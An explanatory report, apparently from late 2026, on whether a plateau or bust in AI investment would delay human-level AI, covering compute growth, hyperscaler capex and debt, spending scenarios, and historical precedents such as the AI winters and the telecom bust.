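# Would a stalled AI boom still lead to human-level AI later this century?

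## What drives the AI boom, and what would count as a stall?

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and much of the improvement has come from using similar methods on a larger scale. Engineers build a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They train it by feeding it data, comparing its outputs with reference answers and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained this way on trillions of pieces of text. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, done on specialised chips in large data centres, so better models have generally cost more money.

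The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have sharply increased their spending on chips, data centres and researchers each year. A stall occurs if that rapid growth ends, for any reason, before anyone has built human-level AI.

### The four factors

Four quantities account for most of the growth in what developers put into a new model. The first is the money they spend on computing. The second is price-performance, the computing power that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which rises as chips improve. The third is the share of their computing that developers use for training rather than for answering customers' questions or running experiments. The fourth is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computation.

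These quantities multiply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model:

training compute = dollars spent on training × FLOP per dollar

where the dollars spent on training are the whole computing budget times the share that training gets. Effective compute then adds the gain from better methods since some base year:

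effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

Suppose a company spends a tenth of its $10 billion computing budget, or $1 billion, on training one model. If a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, the training run uses 10^27 FLOP. If methods have become ten times as efficient since the base year, the model's effective compute is 10^28 FLOP, the amount a developer using the base year's methods would have needed to train an equally good model.

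*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers charity 80,000 Hours revised in October 2026, estimates that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year. Spending contributed a factor of 2.5, faster chips 1.3, and a better fit between chips and AI work another 1.3, though the last figure is an extrapolation. Better algorithms contributed a further factor of about three, bringing the growth of effective compute to roughly twelvefold a year. They also account for some, but not all, of the difference in training cost between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and V3, a better model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released about two years later. GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $40 million, while DeepSeek reported $6 million for V3's.

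At those rates, the example company spends $2.5 billion on training after a year, which buys about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. With an algorithmic multiplier of 30, its effective compute is about 1.3 × 10^29. If its training budget instead stays at $1 billion and nothing else changes, it gets 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP and an effective compute of about 5 × 10^28. Growth in effective compute therefore falls from about twelvefold to about fivefold a year, which is a large drop but still very fast progress.

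When quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, add. If one rate falls to zero, the product grows at the sum of the others. Something that grows only because the budget grows, such as the number of chips a company can buy each year at a fixed price, stops growing when the budget does. Budgets cannot multiply by 2.5 every year for long. At that rate, the example company's $1 billion would become about $9.5 trillion after ten years, a little under a tenth of current annual world output, and would exceed all of that output after thirteen years.

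The share of a resource devoted to one use reaches its limit even sooner, because it can't exceed 100%. This has already happened within training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers strengthen whatever led to correct answers, took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and, according to 80,000 Hours, now takes the majority. While the fraction was small, developers could increase the compute for this stage much faster than their total training compute. Now it can grow only about as fast as the total.

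However, the fivefold figure is probably too high for a company on a flat budget, because the algorithmic multiplier rises only as researchers find better methods, and they do that by running experiments, which take compute. The field has also hired more and more people to run those experiments. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. If compute growth and hiring both slow, discoveries should slow too. How much they would slow is one of the main disagreements about what follows a stall.

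Forecasters still use effective compute to measure progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated how much effective compute a given ability would require and when developers would reach that amount. They acknowledged that when they used the length of coding tasks to set the requirement, they could not tell what length corresponded to the ability they cared about, or whether any finite length did.

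### Four events that people confuse

Talk of an AI crash can refer to several different things, and only some of them are stalls.

A fall in AI companies' share prices does not by itself change how much they spend. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than half its market value in the 2022 sell-off, the same year OpenAI trained GPT-4. DeepSeek's cheap models set off another drop in Western AI stocks in early 2025, but spending kept climbing. A long slump could still cause a stall, because young, unprofitable companies depend on investors for the money they spend.

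In a plateau, yearly AI spending stays near its peak but stops growing. This could happen even if investors remain confident, because suppliers may be unable to deliver more. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer on which all the leading AI chips depend. 80,000 Hours points out that after one more doubling, AI chip output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Share prices might stay high throughout. Technical progress might also stay fast for a while, because the same spending would buy better chips each year.

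A bust is a harsher outcome in which spending falls steeply and stays low for years. The familiar cause is a financial crisis, but a war could also cause one. An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and cut off the supply of new AI chips while demand was as strong as ever. Developers could work for some time with the chips they already had, and new American factories might restore supply within a couple of years. If that took much longer, the industry would be in a bust even though the technology had not failed.

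Another possibility is a technical slowdown, in which developers keep raising their budgets but get less improvement for the money. Many observers thought this was happening in 2024, when training bigger models seemed to be producing smaller gains. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems began to work that same year, and the gains resumed. In what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest case against rapid progress, a slowdown could last because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. Models could become superhuman at coding and mathematics but remain poor at vague projects that last for months. Once companies had automated the checkable work, revenue would level off, free models would catch up with paid ones, and investors would stop increasing their investments.

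So a technical slowdown can cause a stall, and this changes what anyone should conclude from one. If a war or a banking crisis cuts off the money, progress slows, but observers learn nothing about how hard human-level AI is to build. If the money dries up because the models disappointed, progress slows by a similar amount and observers also learn that the goal was further off than investors had believed. Two identical spending curves can therefore go with very different dates. (A deliberate pause is different again. Governments or companies could hold back new models for the sake of safety while the data centres went on growing.)

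### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI means AI that does nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. Many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean something similar. 80,000 Hours defines AGI slightly more strictly, as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate dates for three other milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher would let a company replace all its human researchers and outperform the world's best human team working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, which is a higher standard than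 human-level AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that the superhuman researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they gave the expert-dominating system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The dates are close because these forecasters expect an AI that can do AI research to improve itself quickly. Without that assumption, the gap between milestones grows. In 80,000 Hours' middle scenario, an automated coder arrives in the early 2030s, and AI that beats experts generally follows either a year later or after a slower climb of three to ten years. The choice of definition alone can therefore change the forecast date by most of a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other endpoints people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including the first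 large effect on the physical world and the moment when humans can no longer change course. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

### Where capabilities stand at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate. By September 2026 the best models had time horizons of more than 16 hours at a 50% success rate, beyond what the original tasks could measure, and about three hours at 80%. The time horizon had doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since. That same September, GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of math problems released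 a little over a year earlier that its designers had meant to keep beyond AI's reach.

The newest measurements show continued progress, but also clear weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, contains a forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute. That slowdown had not clearly arrived by November.

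At Anthropic, progress had even sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's staff, during 11 weeks inside the company, found that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They credited most of the gain to help from AI. METR cautions that the index behind the 1.9 figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

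Benchmark results don't yet carry over very far to ordinary work, if *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, is right. Naam used data that Google and OpenAI had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the models handled real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for faulty tools and impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular area might be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap but still leaves a sizable one.

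Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of how fast horizons grow look more reliable than estimates of their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

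Models at the end of 2026 match or beat skilled people at many well-defined technical tasks that take hours. They are much less dependable on messy work, questions of judgement and projects that last months, which make up a large part of most office jobs.

### The question

If the AI Futures forecasters are right, human-level AI will probably arrive before investment has time to stall. This report is about what happens if investment plateaus or collapses first. Would progress stop, crawl or continue steadily, and by how many years would the date of human-level AI shift?

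Suppose human-level AI required five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) more effective compute than today's models. Nobody knows the true gap, and five is only a convenient number. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, developers would close the gap in under five years; at fivefold growth, they would take about seven. At 50% a year it would take 28 years, and at 5% more than two centuries. Any steady rate above about 17% a year would still produce human-level AI before 2100. If the gap were ten orders of magnitude instead, the rate would have to be about 37%.

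Those sums assume constant growth after the stall. But growth could slow as researchers use up the easy discoveries, or speed up if AI systems took over enough of the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the key question about an intelligence explosion is whether that feedback is strong enough to speed up progress even when compute stays fixed. He considers the question open.

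## How could AI investment stop growing, and who would keep paying?

At the end of 2026 the AI industry is spending more than ever, but investors have become less confident of getting their money back. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres (capital expenditure, or capex), 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned capex for the whole of 2026 at $720–740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have told investors to expect higher capex in 2027. A report by the investment bank Jefferies, summarised by NDTV Profit, puts the four companies' total for that year at $1.04 trillion.

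Reaching that total would take growth of about 42%, compared with about 70% a year over the previous two years. But such forecasts have been far too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts had raised their 2027 estimates for the four companies and Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, by an average of 183%, whereas a normal revision over the past decade was 33%.

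### The money in early December 2026

Capex now absorbs most of the cash these companies earn. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the year to September, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* cites an estimate that the four and Oracle had also committed to $1.65 trillion of future spending, mostly data-centre leases and equipment orders, that does not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Their reported debt was about $1.35 trillion.

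Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after its October results, and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost 6.7% that month. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that by 19 November the broader Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% from its early-October level. Shareholders were reacting partly to AI spending, but also to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of tougher rules on data centres, and to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over his personal relationships.

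Another sell-off followed on 4 December. Nvidia fell almost 8% after a report that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% after news of weak sales at OpenAI. Anthropic rose 4% that day, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*.

Anthropic's shares have swung widely in the few weeks since the company went public. It sold them at $83 and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that about half of the institutions that applied got no shares. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, fell below $83 within a week, and by 3 December were 45% above the offering price. Before the offering, however, prospective investors had lowered their valuation of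 the company from up to $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion a month later, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Lenders have distinguished between AI companies more sharply than shareholders have. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield (the yearly return to a buyer at the going price) of 9.675%. The yield reached about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and almost 18% by late November. Investors can also buy insurance against a company's default. In late November, this insurance cost 13.1% of the insured sum per year for CoreWeave, 3.6% for Oracle and under 1% for Alphabet, according to the German market report *KI-Schulden* (2026). CoreWeave's price implies a 68% chance of default, though so few people trade these contracts that a handful of deals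 can move the price. The price for Oracle rose to a record 3.85% on 4 December. The rating agency S&P rates Oracle's debt one notch above junk, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

There is also strong evidence against a stall in investment. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 110% from a year earlier. It expects total revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, which has an extra week. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% and Google's 103%. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley economists, who think that demand for computing still exceeds supply and that American capital spending on AI will rise again in 2027.

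More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, so it is largely their capex counted a second time. It shows that they are spending, but gives little evidence of whether the spending will be profitable. Cloud growth is better evidence, but some of it comes from AI developers spending investors' money. For example, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google supply Anthropic with chips and data centres, and they helped lead a $26 billion private share sale alongside its flotation. The most useful evidence is what ordinary customers pay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier.

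### How the growth could end

Companies pay for data centres years before they earn the money back, so revenue from customers has to keep rising substantially even after capex levels off. Alphabet says that about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If the four companies split $1 trillion of spending the same way, they would have to earn about $108 billion a year for six years just to recover the cost of one year's equipment. If they spent $1 trillion every year, the annual cost of equipment wearing out would eventually reach $650 billion.

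OpenAI's revenue is already below the company's internal target. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). The article cites a source who told CNBC that earlier reports of about $70 billion had included gross revenue from partnerships. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualised revenue was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the target. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that commitment would be almost four times its current revenue each year.

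OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it can wait for sales to recover. People familiar with its finances mostly blamed the weak sales on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and some customers may have chosen Anthropic instead. If so, the data centres stay just as full. Investment growth would be in serious danger if revenue fell short across the whole industry.

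Debt could spread one company's trouble to others. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI and has paid for them partly by borrowing and selling shares. If OpenAI cut its orders, Oracle would still owe its lenders. Oracle says it has now raised all the money for that contract, so it no longer risks running out of funds halfway, but it could still lose OpenAI as a customer.

CoreWeave is more fragile. It owed $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million in interest during the third quarter. If it had to replace all that debt at 18%, its interest bill would grow to $8.4 billion a year, about two and a half times what it pays now. It doesn't have to replace all of it at once, and it can still borrow cheaply for the right project. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, another German report, lenders competed to provide a $4.35 billion loan at about three percentage points over the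 reference rate because it was backed by chips serving a contract with Meta. Nervous lenders may therefore keep financing construction at first, but only for projects backed by a richer company.

Supply shortages can limit AI investment even when money is available. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, also points to shortages of electricity and grid connections. Limits like these would keep spending flat while customers were still waiting for computing capacity.

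Regulation could have a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks rally* reports that investors expected harsher rules on data-centre construction after the midterms. Just before the vote, the consultancy Oxford Economics thought a nationwide pause on new data centres was unlikely and expected state and local governments to matter more. A company that is refused permission in one state can build in another, but it loses time and may have less power available there.

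The boom is also large enough to raise its own borrowing costs. Oxford Economics expects a longer boom to keep inflation high, which would keep the Federal Reserve from lowering interest rates. Jefferies calculates that AI investment contributed 1.39 percentage points of the American economy's 2.1% growth over the year to September. If investment stopped rising, most of that contribution would disappear, and the weaker economy could reduce the advertising and retail income that helps pay for the data centres.

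Long lead times, the delays between planning a project and using it, make all these problems harder to manage. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time.

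Epoch expected investors to wait and see what one generation of data centres earned before they paid for a much larger one. Because each wait would be longer than the last, growth would slow. A single company would reach a trillion-dollar stock of computing around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend from 2024 to 2025 implied. Epoch allowed that the effect might be only half as strong, since builders sometimes move much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

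So far companies have mostly dealt with long lead times by committing money earlier. At the end of September Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months before. Of that, $203 billion is due in the financial year that begins early in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Commitments on this scale could produce a sharper fall in investment than Epoch had in mind. If demand weakened in 2027, companies would keep taking delivery for a year or two, end up with more computing capacity than they could sell, and then order very little.

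### Could shares crash without taking investment down?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has argued that AI shares could crash without investment falling much. The hyperscalers' main businesses hold up fairly well in recessions, so a lower share price need not change what they can afford. He later said this had become less plausible, because companies now borrow much more to buy computing power and their capital spending has grown so large relative to revenue.

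The latest accounts suggest that the hyperscalers could nearly sustain 2026's spending without new money from lenders or shareholders. In the third quarter, Amazon's cash flow fell short by nearly $35 billion and Alphabet's by about $9 billion, while Microsoft had a surplus of $18.6 billion. The combined shortfall of these three was about $25 billion, and Meta also ran short. The four companies therefore covered at most $185 billion of their $210 billion capex from their own cash, and $185 billion a quarter is about $740 billion a year. This estimate is rough, because accounting for leases varies and Amazon can't spend Microsoft's surplus. To reach $1 trillion in 2027, the hyperscalers would need outside money or higher earnings.

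Events since October fit Todd's original view reasonably well. Share prices fell as the companies confirmed that they would spend more in 2027, and three weeks later Nvidia forecast record sales. But a few weeks is a short test, because companies had placed their orders long before share prices fell.

Todd also points out that, because of past investment, cutting capex today might not affect the supply of computing for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. One reader had suggested to him that falling investment and disappointing models would reinforce each other, but thought this less likely after considering the delay. The argument applies best to a short drop in investment. Todd agrees that AI progress would slow a lot for as long as investment stayed well below its peak.

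### Who would keep paying?

The hyperscalers would be the most important source of money after a crash, because they have both profitable businesses to defend and the cash to do it. Changwon Chung of the Japanese bank Nomura told The Straits Times that companies fear losing even their core business if they fall behind in AI, and Nomura puts the chance that the spending race continues at 75%. That fear is strongest while rivals are still spending. If several companies cut back together, the others could follow at little risk, and they would no longer keep spending out of fear.

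Paying users would keep existing models running. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, although it still loses money under standard accounting rules. It had about $230 billion in cash after its IPO. Action News Jax's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* reports that the company has committed to spend $900 billion on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The cash would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, so Anthropic could probably survive a long period without new investment.

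An AI company short of money might cut research. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay written when OpenAI was worth about $260 billion, argues that in a bear market investors would push developers to build products such as customer-service agents instead of superhuman AI researchers. One commenter replied that OpenAI's main way to improve its profits would be to slash research spending, much of which goes on computing. Serving customers and training a better model are separate costs, so a company can keep serving customers while it postpones training a better model.

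The essay underestimated how long investors would stay patient. It treated a trillion-dollar OpenAI and half a trillion dollars a year of data-centre investment as doubtful, and both have happened. It also assumed that tools for AI research would earn little, but Anthropic's coding tools have been among its best-selling products, and the same abilities help its own staff with research. A developer under pressure to make money could therefore keep improving some of the abilities that matter most for later progress, though it would have less reason to pay for research with no obvious customer.

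Governments and armed forces have their own reasons to buy AI. Nvidia's "sovereign AI" revenue, which comes from national projects, more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. The Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Such spending could keep several research groups and data centres running through a bust. Replacing the hyperscalers' spending would be much harder, because it would take $1 trillion a year, roughly the entire American defence budget.

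Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that Chinese AI is less exposed than American AI to a financial shock, because it draws on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital, and because its developers favour small, cheap, open models with practical uses. If American companies raised their prices and turned to premium and military customers, Chinese companies could win over much of the developing world, as they did with mobile phones and solar power.

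As part of this argument, Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a performance plateau, but METR's time horizons have kept lengthening quickly through 2026. A bust could still come from finance alone, so this mistake doesn't remove China's advantage. The larger problem is that the argument is about who would sell AI, and winning customers with cheap models is different from funding much more expensive ones. Jefferies also says Chinese companies are concentrating on economical computing and workable businesses instead of AGI. If they continued this way, they would spread AI widely and make it more efficient, but they would not replace the lost American investment.

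Chinese buyers could not easily rescue Nvidia, the main chip supplier. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper products to China in its latest quarter, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing sales there, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Beijing might decide to spend far more if American developers faltered. Another commenter on *Finance and AI Timelines* expected the American and Chinese governments to step in once private money ran out, for fear of losing the race. That is plausible, but it depends on politicians still believing in the technology after investors have stopped.

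### Three spending paths

Three paths cover most of what could happen to spending in a stall. Each starts with the four hyperscalers spending $1 trillion in 2027, with later years in constant dollars. In both bust paths, spending falls to $250 billion a year, about what the four spent in 2024. These are round assumptions for comparing outcomes, and the totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

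| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–2032, per year | 2033–2037 | 2038–2040, per year | Total, 2027–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion per year | $1 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Bust with recovery | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $250 billion | rises 32% a year, back to $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $8.6 trillion |
| Lasting bust | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion per year | $250 billion | $4.5 trillion |

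Some analysts already expect something close to this plateau. Ma reports a projection that the four companies and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion annually from 2027 to 2030. Taken literally, that means spending stops growing after 2027. Limits on power and chip supply could cause this, and so could investors who are willing to support the current level of spending but nothing higher.

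In a bust with recovery, AI revenue disappoints or credit dries up, and the hyperscalers stop ordering while they fill the data centres they already have. By the estimate above, they could afford to spend far more than $250 billion from their own cash, so spending would fall this far mostly because they had decided more computing wasn't worth buying. Orders would return once customers had used up the spare capacity, old servers needed replacing, or a new advance made investment attractive again. Earlier technologies, including railways and the internet, have followed this course.

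A lasting bust would need a more durable cause. Companies might conclude that larger models would never earn back their cost, even as customers kept buying existing kinds of AI, or a war might cut off advanced chips for many years. Even then, the four companies would invest $4.5 trillion between 2027 and 2040, more than twice all their capital spending to date.

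## What happened to earlier technologies when their funding collapsed?

AI research has lost funding twice before, in the 1970s and around 1990, in periods known as AI winters. Work continued both times, and some of it led directly to today's models. Chips and the internet also kept improving after investors pulled out in 2000. But astronauts stopped landing on the Moon in 1972, and airlines stopped flying passengers at supersonic speeds in 2003, so steady progress after a funding collapse is common but not guaranteed.

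### The first AI winter

In the early 1970s, governments paid for most AI research, and a handful of universities did most of it. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but sharply criticised basic research on robots and language. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), money for basic research dried up quickly. Some researchers carried on elsewhere. Christopher Longuet-Higgins left Edinburgh in 1974 for Sussex, where he developed computer vision algorithms that laid the groundwork for much of later image recognition.

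DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the main American funder of AI research. Lighthill's criticisms prompted the Pentagon to review its own AI programme, and DARPA then moved money from robotics and undirected research to projects with a military purpose. DARPA also ended a programme on understanding continuous speech, which had cost $3 million a year since 1971. Its managers disagreed about whether the results had met the target, and they did not fund the five-year follow-up they had planned.

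The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) follows James and Janet Baker, who worked on speech as students at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of their colleagues tried to give computers rules of grammar and knowledge of the speaker. The Bakers instead used statistics to calculate which words were likely to follow one another and which sounds matched them. They took the method to IBM in 1975, where their program recognised 1,000 words but needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. In 1979 they moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition within three years. They then founded Dragon Systems and kept it going with custom projects, government contracts and simpler products. In late 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech. Dragon released a dictation program with a 23,000-word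 vocabulary in 1997.

A spoken sentence lasts a few seconds, so keeping up with a speaker required a machine about a thousand times as fast as the one at IBM, at a price ordinary customers could pay. People who bought personal computers for word processing and spreadsheets financed that improvement, which Dragon could never have afforded. A popular product came 21 years after DARPA's cancellation, but DARPA had resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, so slow computers probably account for more of the delay than the missing grants do.

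### The second AI winter

DARPA returned to AI on a larger scale in 1983, when it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on a programme called Strategic Computing. Meanwhile, companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many turned out to be so brittle that a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless.

The cuts that followed were smaller than the term "winter" suggests. According to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the AI and robotics budget of DARPA's computing office fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. DARPA also cancelled a self-driving military vehicle months after it had driven itself across open country. The budget that included DARPA's basic AI research later fell from $35 million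 in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, according to the National Research Council. By comparison, spending falls by three-quarters in both bust paths in the previous section.

Jacob Schwartz, the official who made the first round of cuts, accepted that AI was possible in principle, but he thought computers were still too slow and existing methods would not scale up. He compared a crash programme to trying to row to the Moon with more oarsmen. He raised funding for speech recognition and for Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and started funding neural networks, which the original programme had largely ignored. Navlab's successor used neural networks and drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway.

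The winter was much harder on the companies that built computers specifically for AI. These computers, called Lisp machines, ran the programming language that most AI researchers preferred, and DARPA paid $2.8 million for its first 30 in 1984. The Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* reports that by 1986 researchers' preference had shifted almost entirely to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which cost a third or a quarter as much. Revenue at Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million two years later. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993 (Los Angeles Times, *Symbolics Inc. Seeks Chapter 11 Protection*, 1993).

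*Symbolics Lisp Machines*, an insider's account, explains that workstation makers could "piggyback" on the ever cheaper processors of Intel, Motorola and IBM, while Symbolics struggled to keep up. A slowdown in defence spending also hurt the company. But AI researchers lost very little when the industry that made their specialised hardware collapsed, because they could buy better machines elsewhere.

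Neural networks benefited from the same cheap computing. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each parameter contributed to a network's error and therefore how to adjust that parameter. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used backpropagation to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns across a whole image. The network learned to read handwritten postcodes in about three days on a Sun workstation. Banks used later versions to read cheques, so the work had customers even while AI was out of fashion.

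In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto trained a much larger convolutional network on 1.2 million photographs and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Each card could do more than a trillion operations per second, hundreds of thousands of times as many as LeCun's workstation. The researchers had also improved the method, but gamers had paid for most of the extra computing power, and internet users had supplied the photographs.

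AI funding had almost no influence on the price of computing in those years. US federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, was $274 million in 1988, while the world's chip makers sold about $45 billion of chips. Even if researchers had spent every dollar on chips, they would have bought only about 0.6% of the total, so cutting their budgets could not slow the improvement of the computers they depended on.

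More money might still have brought the revival sooner. A supercomputer at Sandia, an American government laboratory, reached a trillion operations per second around the end of 1996 and cost about $50 million. With a machine like that, neural-network researchers could have tried large experiments up to 15 years earlier than they did, although they would have lacked the photographs. So the winters show that a small field can survive on other industries' progress, but may wait a long time for that progress to make its experiments affordable.

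### The telecom and dot-com bust

The telecom boom was much closer in size to today's AI boom. The United States deregulated telecommunications in 1996, and new companies rushed to build networks for the internet. They spent over $100 billion on fibre-optic cable between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to new technology and new regulations, which made demand hard to forecast. The forecasts turned out to be far too high.

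Network operators kept spending after their business weakened. Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* says their revenue peaked in 1998 and their capital spending in 2000. Even after managers noticed the slowdown, contracts of two to three years obliged them to finish their networks. Hyperscalers with large purchase commitments could face the same problem.

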